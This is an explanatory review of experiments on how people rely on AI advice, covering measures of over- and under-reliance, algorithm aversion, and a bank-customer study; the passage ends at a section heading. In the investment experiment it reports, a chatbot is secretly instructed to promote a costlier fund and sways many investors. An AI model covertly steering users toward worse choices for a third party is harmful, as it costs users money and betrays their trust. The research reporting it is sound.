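# How people use AI advice: over-reliance, conformity and human review in experiments

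## When does following an AI's advice count as relying on it too much?

In AI-advised decision making, a computer model recommends an answer, and a person sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a scan on which a model has already marked a suspicious spot, a loan officer sees a risk score next to an application, or someone with savings asks a chatbot which fund to buy. Organisations that use AI this way usually say that it keeps a human in control and that the pair should make fewer mistakes than either would alone, since each can catch errors the other misses.

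Whether a person and an AI together make fewer mistakes depends on what the person does with the AI's advice. Researchers call this behaviour reliance, and they can observe it in experiments. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude that people report in questionnaires. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

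In the simplest sense, over-reliance means following wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These definitions depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which nobody knows when deciding, so someone can follow wrong advice for good reasons. Judging when following it is a mistake requires looking at how experiments measure advice-taking.

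### A first answer, the advice, a final answer

Most experiments use the judge-advisor procedure, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to study advice between people. The "judge" is the person who decides, and the "advisor" is the source of the advice. In each trial the judge first answers alone, then sees the advice and either keeps or changes that answer.

Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants first read only the text, chose an answer and rated their confidence in it. Then they saw the AI's verdict and could revise both the answer and the rating. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment.

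Experimenters ask for a first answer before showing the AI's advice because a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI may have changed their mind or may have held that view all along. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collect a first answer for this reason. The procedure is somewhat unrealistic, since at work the recommendation is often on the screen before the person has thought about the case. People who have just committed to an answer may also defend it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to estimate whether defendants would face re-arrest. Some gave a first answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and others saw it from the start, with no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed those data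 and suggest that the conclusion should be re-examined.

### Agreement and switching

In an invented example, a reader and an AI each judge whether the same 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake. Both are right about 48, only the AI is right about 22, only the reader is right about 16, and both are wrong about 14. The reader alone therefore scores 64 (48 + 16) and the AI alone scores 70 (48 + 22). They agree on 62 reviews, including the 14 that both get wrong, and disagree on 38. If the reader then sees the AI's answers and keeps every answer the AI agrees with, only the 38 disagreements can change the reader's score.

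The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the AI's. It is easy to compute, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the reader relied on the AI. A reader who ignores the AI completely still has an agreement rate of 62%, because the reader and the AI agreed on 62 of the 100 reviews before any advice appeared.

The switch rate avoids this by measuring the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. The reader who ignores the AI has a switch rate of zero, and one who switches in an average of 22.8 of the 38 disagreements has a rate of 60%. The two measures can differ a great deal in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had online participants in Japan make yes/no predictions from short profiles: whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend within two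 years, and whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. Participants were right 64% of the time before advice, and each AI was right exactly 70% of the time, much as in the invented example. Among participants who saw a single AI, agreement rates ran from 80% to 86%, but switch rates were 54% for income, 33% for reoffending and 43% for dating.

The switch rate also misses some influence. When an AI agrees with someone, their answer stays the same, but they may become more confident in it. Tsuchiya and Baba found that confidence rose after advice in most of their conditions. The larger problem is that neither rate accounts for whether the person or the AI was right, so a 60% switch rate could come from someone who uses advice very well or from someone who switches at random.

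### Weight of advice

For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from the first answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the reader gives a probability that a review is genuine instead of answering "genuine" or "fake". The reader starts at 30%, the AI's estimate is 80%, and the reader settles on 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean that the reader kept the first estimate, and 1 would mean that the reader adopted the AI's. The main advantage of this measure is that it detects shifts too small to change the verdict. If the reader had stopped at 45%, the weight would be 0.3, but the verdict would still be "fake" and the switch rate would not capture the change.

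The measure is undefined when the advice equals the person's first answer, because the denominator is zero, so trials in which the adviser merely confirms that answer drop out. When the advice and the first answer are close, small movements produce extreme values. For example, a reader who starts at 30%, hears 32% and moves to 40% gets a weight of 5. Researchers often cut such values back to the range from 0 to 1, or discard them, and the choice can shift the average. The average can also hide differences between people. If half the participants ignore the advice and the other half adopt it entirely, the mean is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway toward the advice.

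Putting more weight on advice is not better in itself, either. If the review in the example is fake, any move from 30% towards 80% made the reader's estimate less accurate.

### Measures that depend on who was right

To bring correctness in, Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements in two. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, and it is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, and it is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Perfect use of advice would put both at 100%. In the example RAIR concerns the 22 reviews that only the AI gets right, and RSR the 16 that only the reader gets right. The final score is then

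48 + 22 × RAIR + 16 × RSR

A reader who switches in 60% of the 38 disagreements, without any sense of when the AI is right, makes on average 13.2 of the 22 available corrections and keeps 6.4 of the 16 right answers that the AI disputes. This reader's RAIR is 60%, RSR is 40%, and score is 67.6. A reader with some ability to tell good advice from bad, whose RAIR is 75% and RSR is 60%, makes 16.5 corrections and keeps 9.6 right answers on average, for a score of 74.1. The two readers switch almost equally often, in 22.8 and 22.9 disagreements respectively.

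| How the reader responds | Agreement rate | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 62% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 64 |
| Switches in 60% of disagreements, at random | 85% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 67.6 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Switches with some discrimination | 85% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 74.1 |
| Switches seldom, and only when the AI is right | 72% | 27% | 46% | 100% | 74.1 |
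| Discriminates perfectly | 84% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 86 |

Two readers in the table both score 74.1, although one switches more than twice as often as the other. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al., 2023) makes the general point that two changes to a system can raise accuracy by the same amount, one by making people follow the AI less and the other by making them follow it more. Even the perfect reader, who always chooses correctly between their own answer and the AI's, scores only 86, because both answers are wrong on 14 reviews.

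RAIR and RSR only make sense as a pair. Someone who switches at random in a fraction *s* of disagreements will have a RAIR of *s* and an RSR of 1 − *s*, which add up to 100%. Any excess over 100% measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each. These add up to 101.5%, which means that participants switched in 30% of cases when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong. They were reluctant to switch, and there is little evidence that they were good at choosing when. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the high RSR as a sign that people could spot wrong advice. A second group, who saw the words that had influenced the verdict highlighted in the text, did somewhat better, with a RAIR of 38.9% and an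 RSR of 69.5%, which add up to 108.4%.

The same sum for Tsuchiya and Baba's single-AI groups is 108% for income, 109% for reoffending and 98% for dating. These figures are rough because they add averages over participants, but people showed little skill at picking out the AI's mistakes in any of the three tasks.

### What it takes to beat the AI

When a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, researchers speak of synergy, or of complementary performance. In the example the AI, with 70, is the one to beat, and the condition follows from the formula for the final score. The AI alone gets 48 + 22. The reader with advice gets 48 + 22 × RAIR + 16 × RSR. Subtract one from the other and the reader comes out ahead only if

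16 × RSR > 22 × (1 − RAIR)

The left side is the number of correct answers the reader keeps when the AI is wrong, and the right side is the number of the AI's corrections the reader rejects. The reader with a RAIR of 75% keeps 9.6 correct answers and rejects 5.5 corrections, and so gets 4.1 more answers right than the AI, which gets 70.

The condition is hard to meet when the person rejects many of the AI's corrections. With a RAIR of 75%, an RSR just above 34% is enough. With a RAIR of 50%, the person rejects 11 corrections and needs an RSR above 69%. Below a RAIR of about 27%, even perfect self-reliance is not enough, because the person rejects more than 16 corrections and has only 16 correct answers to defend against wrong advice. These thresholds depend on the mix of cases. With a stronger AI, the person has fewer correct answers to defend and must accept nearly all of the AI's corrections.

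Schemmer and colleagues define reliance on a given task as appropriate if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, whatever the combination of RAIR and RSR. Participants in their own study did not meet this standard.

### When following wrong advice is the sensible policy

Now suppose the reader cannot tell good advice from bad and can choose only how often to switch. With a switch rate of *s*, the score is 48 + 22*s* + 16(1 − *s*), or 64 + 6*s*. The score rises with *s*, so the reader does best by always following the AI, which gives a score of 70.

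This reader now gives up all 16 right answers that the AI disputed, so RSR is zero. An experimenter who looked only at these cases would report the worst over-reliance possible. Yet resisting the AI without knowing when it is wrong would lower the reader's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise found that people who blindly follow an AI more often can become more accurate without getting better at telling its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

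When people are more accurate than the AI but can't tell its good advice from its bad, they do best to ignore it. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was right about 86% of reviews in general, but the experimenters chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong about half of them, which gave them enough mistakes to study. Participants who got advice without explanations scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% after seeing the advice. Someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements with an adviser 5.5 points less accurate would be expected to lose about the same amount, 1.6 points. Schemmer and colleagues called the low RAIR (the share of initially wrong answers that participants corrected when the AI was right) a severe case of under-reliance. On those 16 reviews, though, people who could not sort the advice would have done best to ignore it.

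How a person should use AI advice depends on what they could know about the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If an AI's mistakes follow no pattern that a person could learn, the person should always follow the AI when it is better on average than they are, and never when it is worse. Judging case by case can help only if there is such a pattern.

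Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, name two standards for judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person followed advice that turned out to be right and rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person followed the AI in cases where, on the information available, it was more likely to be right than they were. Fok and Weld think the second is the better goal. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) similarly define appropriate reliance as relying on an AI system where it is more accurate than humans.

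Fok and Weld use a maze as an example. If an AI says only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person can solve the whole maze, which makes the advice pointless, or else must believe the AI blindly or disregard it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and reject the answer when the path runs through a wall. Accepting a path through a wall is over-reliance in any sense, but accepting a bare "yes" that turns out to be wrong, from a usually reliable AI, is over-reliance only in the outcome-graded sense.

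The strategy-graded standard implies that a person adds nothing to accuracy if always following the AI is the best they can do. Fok and Weld ask whether the AI should then work alone. There can be other reasons to keep a person involved, and Schemmer and colleagues mention the responsibility that people bear for high-stakes decisions.

Even researchers who look only at outcomes count them differently. When the AI is wrong on 30 reviews, the reader who switches at random in 60% of disagreements ends up sharing its wrong answer on 23.6 of them, an over-reliance rate of 79%. That count includes 14 reviews that the reader had already got wrong unaided, where the AI only confirmed the error. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and say that 10 of their 22 studies take it. Schemmer and colleagues leave out those 14 reviews, so the reader gives in to the AI in 9.6 of 16 cases, or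 60%. Raees and Papangelis also print a formula that divides the 9.6 by all 38 disagreements, which gives 25%. The reader behaves the same way in all three calculations, so a headline such as "people over-relied in a quarter of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the researchers counted.

### Splitting the loss

Guo and colleagues start from a contradiction in the literature. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow the advice too little. Yet when researchers break down the errors, most of the loss seems to come from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they follow it too much.

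A reader who switches to the AI's answer at random can appear to rely on it too much and still switch too rarely. This reader scores 67.6, between the 64 they would score alone and the AI's 70, so switching more often would raise the score. Of the 32.4 errors, 9.6 come from giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones and 8.8 from refusing the AI's corrections. Over-reliance therefore appears to be the bigger problem, but reducing it by making the reader more suspicious of all the AI's advice would lower the score.

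To fix this, they compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ, which amounts to the switch rate in the judge-advisor procedure. The *rational baseline* is the best score possible when always choosing the same side, so it equals the higher of the person's score and the AI's, which is 70 in the example. The *rational benchmark* is the best score possible when using all the information in each case. Over-reliance means choosing the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker does, and under-reliance means choosing it less often.

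Guo and colleagues divide the loss, the gap between the benchmark and the person's actual score, into two parts. They calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to choose the AI exactly as often as the person did. The gap between the benchmark and that score is *reliance loss*, which comes from choosing the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining gap, between that score and the person's actual score, is *discrimination loss*, which comes from choosing the AI in the wrong cases.

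Suppose the hotel reviews contain enough clues for an ideal reader to get all 38 disagreements right. The benchmark is then 86, and the ideal switch rate is 22 out of 38, or 58%. The random switcher, at 60%, switches slightly too often. An ideal reader forced to switch at that rate would accept all 22 corrections and 0.8 wrong answers, and score 85.2. The random switcher scores 18.4 points below the benchmark, of which 0.8 are reliance loss and 17.6 are discrimination loss. For the reader who scores 74.1, reliance loss is 0.9 points and discrimination loss is 11. Telling either of them to trust the AI a little less would gain less than a point.

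Now suppose that the reviews contain no clue about which side is right. The best policy is then to always follow the AI, so the benchmark drops to 70 and the ideal switch rate becomes 100%. The same reader, still switching at random 60% of the time, now under-relies on the AI by 2.4 points. There is no discrimination loss, because the reviews offer no way to tell when the AI is right. The diagnosis has changed because the task contains different information, even though the reader behaves the same way.

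Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one of them, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants answer logic questions from the American law-school entrance test with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not help, and Bansal's team suspected that they made people over-rely on it. The reanalysis also found that participants chose the AI's answer more often than the ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions reduced it far more. If that is right, lowering people's general trust in the AI would do little good, and designers should instead help them recognise the cases in which it tends to fail.

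Another reanalysis, of a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan that also used hotel reviews, had a different result. The AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing from seeing the human answers too, and always following the AI would have beaten the participants' own decisions. An experiment like that can hardly show people improving on the AI, whatever the interface.

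The method's weak point is its benchmark. Almost every real review or logic question is different, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on a given kind of case. The paper's main estimate treats the observed outcomes as if an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen them, which makes the benchmark too high and inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower figure but does not change their conclusions. How much a real person could have known still has to be estimated.

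The measures covered here also assume that each case has one right answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have tested them mostly on classification tasks. Many tasks people now give generative AI, such as drafting a letter, have no single right answer. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers, so the published rates provide little evidence about professionals.

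### Automation bias and conformity

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other available information. The term comes from cockpit-simulation research in the 1990s, in which Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues watched pilots act on faulty automated alerts that their other instruments contradicted, and overlook problems that the automation had failed to report. Automation bias is over-reliance in the stricter sense because the pilots could have caught the error by checking another gauge. A switch rate alone cannot establish it, since the experimenter has to show that the person had access to contrary information and did not use it.

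When there are several advisers, a person may also follow them because of how many there are. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people go along with others because the others seem likely to be right. In normative conformity, they do so because of social pressure or a wish to be accepted. Normative conformity is the usual explanation for part of Solomon Asch's finding in the 1950s that people joined a unanimous group in an obvious error on 37% of trials.

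Informational conformity can be reasonable. If five advisers reach the same answer independently, and each is right more often than not, their agreement is strong evidence. It is much weaker evidence if all five learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, and a person who cannot see how they came to agree has little way of knowing which is the case. Normative conformity cannot be justified this way in a task with a right answer, because the wish to fit in has no bearing on whether, for example, a hotel review is fake.

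The switch rate counts people who switch out of deference and people who switch out of discomfort in the same way. Tsuchiya and Baba tried to separate them by asking participants afterwards whether they had felt pressure from the AIs and whether the AIs had seemed more intelligent than the participants themselves. They then checked which answers were associated with more frequent switching.

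## Do people follow an AI's advice more than a person's?

The switch rate and the weight of advice measure how far people move towards an adviser, but testing whether it matters that the adviser is a machine also requires a human adviser for comparison. Researchers have made this comparison in different ways. Some ask people which adviser they would rather have, which measures a stated preference. Others give everyone the same advice and change only the name of its source, so any difference in how far people move is an effect of the label. Others let an AI and real people each write their own advice. If people then follow the AI more, they may be responding to the label or to better arguments. Findings that appear to contradict each other often come from different designs.

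### Giving up on an algorithm after it errs

Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical rules often predict better than human experts. Later research supported him in many fields, but people still made little use of algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion and proposed a cause for it.

In five experiments, people earned money from forecasts, such as how well business-school students would do, given the information in their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Others saw a human's forecasts, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. The model forecast more accurately, so it was the better choice, but participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those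 who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

Anyone who watches a model forecast will see it make mistakes, because no model forecasts perfectly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research suggesting two reasons why those mistakes weigh so heavily. People may start out expecting too much accuracy from an algorithm, and they doubt that it can learn from an error.

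This is under-reliance by the strategy-graded standard, since the participants had no way to tell which of the better forecaster's predictions would be wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) mentions a partial remedy from later work, which found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its advice.

### The same advice under two names

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation. Using the judge-advisor procedure, they compared the weight of advice between people who believed the advice came from an algorithm and people who believed it came from other humans.

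The workshop report *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes three experiments in which participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one, 202 people made an estimate about a picture. In another, 215 people forecast the popularity of songs, and in the third, 286 people forecast romantic matches. The result for romantic matches is the most surprising, because researchers had expected people to resist an algorithm there. In the picture task, participants who scored higher on a maths test relied more on the algorithm.

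The preference for the algorithm weakened in an experiment with 403 people when participants chose between its estimate and their own, instead of another person's. The preference also seems to depend on who is deciding. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research reporting that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field.

These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg's participants did not learn how earlier advice had turned out, so they had not seen the algorithm make errors, and they mostly compared it with an unknown outsider. Dietvorst's participants had seen errors, and most of them were choosing between the model and their own forecasts. People can think highly of algorithms in general, think even more highly of themselves, and quickly lose confidence in a particular algorithm that makes mistakes.

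The answer also depends on how an experiment describes the human adviser, who may be a stranger, another participant or a specialist. *Knowing About Knowing* cites work in which the descriptions of the human and the algorithm changed how competent each seemed. This could make the same participants look averse to algorithms in one experiment and appreciative of them in another.

### When each pattern appears

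In a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Jackson Lu of the MIT Sloan School of Management and colleagues concluded that people favour AI when they believe it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to them as individuals. Otherwise, people tend to favour a human. According to MIT's announcement, which the National Law Review published as *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), people readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends but may want a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate.

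This account explains why people tend to favor an algorithm's advice on objective tasks and resist it on personal ones. The background research in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also links aversion to subjective or emotional tasks, and to high-risk decisions that raise ethical concerns. Logg's romantic forecasts seem to be an exception, though perhaps only because participants were guessing about strangers, so the algorithm had no personal circumstances of theirs to overlook.

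Another meta-analysis, which the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, divides studies by what participants had to do. People strongly favoured human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. The preference was weaker when they only evaluated advice as bystanders, or when little was at stake. Logg's online estimates were low-stakes decisions, so aversion to AI advice should have been weak in them. The two meta-analyses sort the evidence differently, and they can imply opposite preferences for the same task. If someone is about to bet their savings on a stock forecast, the first implies that they would prefer the AI's advice and the second that they would prefer a person's.

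Experiments on investment also give mixed results. Earlier studies in the paper *Robo-investment aversion* found aversion to algorithms, but in a later one 52% of participants chose an algorithm's advice and 48% a human's, a difference that could easily be chance. The algorithm's share was 47.8% for controversial stocks and 56.5% for others. Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi tested how 3,600 participants in the United States reacted to stock-market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both together. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), participants preferred human expertise, although women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI's forecasts than others did.

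### Following the label against the evidence

Giving an algorithm's advice extra weight can be sensible when someone knows nothing else about the advice, but it is harder to defend when they have information that contradicts it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested this in an experiment with a task that wasn't specific to any profession. Participants made decisions under uncertainty with money at stake, and their choices could affect other people as well as themselves.

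Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available contextual information and their own assessment. This often caused inefficient outcomes for them and undesired effects on third parties.

Klingbeil's participants over-relied on AI in the stricter sense because, unlike the pilots in the automation-bias studies, they had already reached a judgement and gave it up. A warning to "check the other evidence" might therefore not have helped them. The financial incentive did not prevent the over-reliance. However, the task was abstract, so participants could not draw on the professional knowledge or the experience with a particular system that people bring to decisions at work, and either could make them more sceptical.

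### Preferring a person, then following either

What people say about AI advisers poorly predicts how they use the advice. Their preferences are strong but depend on the situation. In experiments that MIT Sloan describes, most people chose a human adviser over a comparably competent AI and would pay more for the human. But they preferred the AI when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing.

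In a study of advice on an ethical dilemma, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, people who had read the AI's advice were less likely to oppose it than people who were only asked which source they preferred. Nearly 650 people took part in three groups. The first group only said whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer, and 72% did not want the AI's. The second group read a human answer and an AI answer, knowing which was which, and said which was more useful. The share against the AI was 53%. It was 46% in the third group, which read the same answers without knowing the sources.

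Seeing the answers therefore reduced the aversion by 19 points, and hiding the label reduced it by a further 7. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could explain the 7-point difference but not the 19-point one. Part of the 19-point difference may come from the change in the question, since choosing an adviser in advance is different from comparing two finished answers.

In 2026 Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, published three experiments in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* that test the same gap with real winnings and losses at stake. Most of the more than 1,250 participants said they would rather receive advice from a human than from an AI. They then made investment decisions, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their decisions. The researchers found no difference in how far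 the two kinds of adviser moved people's decisions. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс, in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* (roughly, "Dislike of AI does not reduce its influence on people"), adds that participants accepted the AI's suggestions regardless of how much they trusted it.

Random assignment matters here because people who pick their own adviser may pick the one they were already inclined to follow. Repeated rounds also help, because they give a steadier measure of each person's behaviour than a single choice. In an earlier presentation of two experiments, probably part of the same series, Musso and Kappes (2023) had 138 people play 32 rounds of the investment game and 578 people play 26. But finding "no difference" in a sample of this size does not rule out a small one. If the participants were divided equally, there were a little over 600 per adviser,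 enough to detect a moderate difference in influence but not a slight one.

Kappes's team compares the result to learning styles, where someone may prefer watching videos and still learn more from a text. Similarly, a dislike of AI influences which adviser people choose but has little effect on how they use a recommendation once they have it. The researchers also note that young people dislike AI more than older people do but also use it more.

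Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found the same difference between preference and behaviour, but a stronger effect of the AI. In three paid experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them. When they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle thinks people are unsure what the AI can do until they see its recommendations. The preference for AI advice weakened when participants saw how the investments were doing along the way. He thinks the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendation. This resembles Dietvorst's finding, but the feedback here was about investments, which can lose money even when the advice is good.

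### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

In most investment experiments, nobody can say for certain which choice was right, because cautious and bold investors may reasonably choose differently. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice that had a right answer for every investor. Each investor first decided how much of a fixed income, between 15 and 100 units per period, to put into an index fund over six periods. They then saw two providers that tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase plus 9% of the final value, and Provider B charged 6 units per purchase plus 3%.

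The final value is the amount left after the purchase fee, multiplied by the share left after the percentage fee and by the index's growth factor. The index's growth is the same for both providers, so it cannot change which one is better. Before index returns, someone who invests 45 units per period keeps 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with Provider A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with Provider B. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Provider A is better up to 66 units and Provider B from 67 upwards. Economists call the worse option dominated because it leaves the investor with less whether the market rises or falls.

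In the experiment, 300 investors chose a provider alone. The others had to exchange between one and ten messages with an adviser. Two groups of 600 talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Investors did not know that the chatbot had instructions to promote one provider, which the researchers drew at random. In tests before the experiment, the model picked the best provider in 99% of 1,000 cases when it had no such instructions. For one group, the chatbot was presented as a neutral assistant. For the other, it belonged to the investor's bank, and investors learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. A third group of 600 talked to an ordinary participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Another 200 investors talked to people who reported working as financial advisers.

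Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 23 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers also moved people in both directions, but less. Professionals had effects closer to the chatbot's. The differences between professionals and the two chatbot versions combined are uncertain, because each of the two professional conditions had only about 100 investors. The difference was 6.4 points when the adviser promoted the better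 fund, significant only at the 10% level, and 3.6 points when the adviser promoted the worse one, not significant.

The experiment did not collect a first answer from each investor, but the group without advice shows roughly what people would have chosen alone. If no adviser drove anyone away from the fund it promoted, then the chatbots, taken together, corrected about 69% of the investors who would have chosen wrongly when they promoted the better fund. When they promoted the worse fund, about 55% of those who would have chosen rightly still chose the better one. For lay advisers the figures are 45% and 77%. These are rough counterparts of RAIR and RSR, and they add up to about 123% for the chatbots and 122% for the lay advisers, against 100% for switching at random. Investors were therefore about equally good at judging advice from either source, but the chatbots changed more of their choices,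 both for better and for worse.

Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's financial interest to make investors more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of good choices was 0.8 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot, with a standard error of 4 points. The data therefore rule out a large protective effect, but not one of several points. The disclosure was also weak, because investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice but not which choice would trigger it or how large it was. A bank's name may even add credibility. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a retirement-investment task in which people's use of AI advice depended on how expert and trustworthy they found the firm behind it. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in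 which an explicit sponsorship notice did not significantly reduce the influence of a chatbot that promoted sponsored products.

Investors who were likely to choose well alone were only partly protected from bad advice. Among those for whom Provider B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but fewer than half did after a chatbot promoted Provider A. These investors tended to have higher financial literacy, although many may have simply picked the lower percentage fee. Investors for whom Provider A was better gained most from good advice. Without advice, 28.1% of them chose it, compared with roughly 74% to 86% when a chatbot promoted it.

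### The label or the argument

Greubel and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show why the chatbot moved people more than lay advisers did, because the chatbot differed from the human advisers both in its label and in what it wrote. In the transcripts, investors sent about as many messages to humans as to chatbots, usually one. The chatbot mentioned fees more often, in 90.8% of conversations against 80.5%, but differences in the types of argument accounted for almost none of the gap in success.

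The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73. Adjusting for this rating reduced the chatbot's lead over human advisers from 12.2 points to 2.2, which is no longer statistically significant. When the analysis also adjusted for writing style, however, the lead was 6.3 points.

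This suggests that much of the advantage lay in the writing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 mini rated advice it had written itself, and it may favour its own style. A repeat with another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, which makes that less likely. The rating model also had access to the investors' replies. Its instructions were to disregard them, but a reply such as "thanks, I'll take that one" could still have raised the score.

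*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that tested whether people respond differently to a conversation partner they believe is an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both groups and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described it as having a fixed position or no real opinion. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with an AI, and that arguing less left them more open to the other side.

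The label could therefore also have contributed to the chatbot's success with investors. However, most of those investors sent only one message, whoever the adviser was, so they had little opportunity to argue back. Choosing between two fee structures also has a right answer, unlike choosing the best time to exercise.

Greubel's investors also had little reason to check the advice. With the experiment's fees and market odds, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, however much they invested, while a human adviser could earn £2.50 by steering them there. People may check advice about their own savings more carefully, or they may defer to it more because a mistake would be costly. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this question with customers of a large savings bank.

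## What did bank customers do with advice from an AI and from a banker who used one?

The savings-bank experiment only partly answers that question, because customers invested the researchers' money, not their own. In other ways it came close to real advice. Yang and colleagues recruited 137 customers visiting two branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks in autumn 2021. The advice came from a working AI model and from bankers at those branches. Unlike Greubel and colleagues, who steered their chatbot, Yang and colleagues did not steer the advice. When it was wrong, it was because loan defaults are hard to predict.

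The bank was considering a new product that would let customers lend money to private borrowers. Customers would earn interest but could lose the money if the borrower stopped paying. In the first stage of the study, an AI and the bankers produced advice on past loans whose outcomes the researchers knew. In the second, customers received this advice under different labels.

### How the AI and the bankers produced the advice

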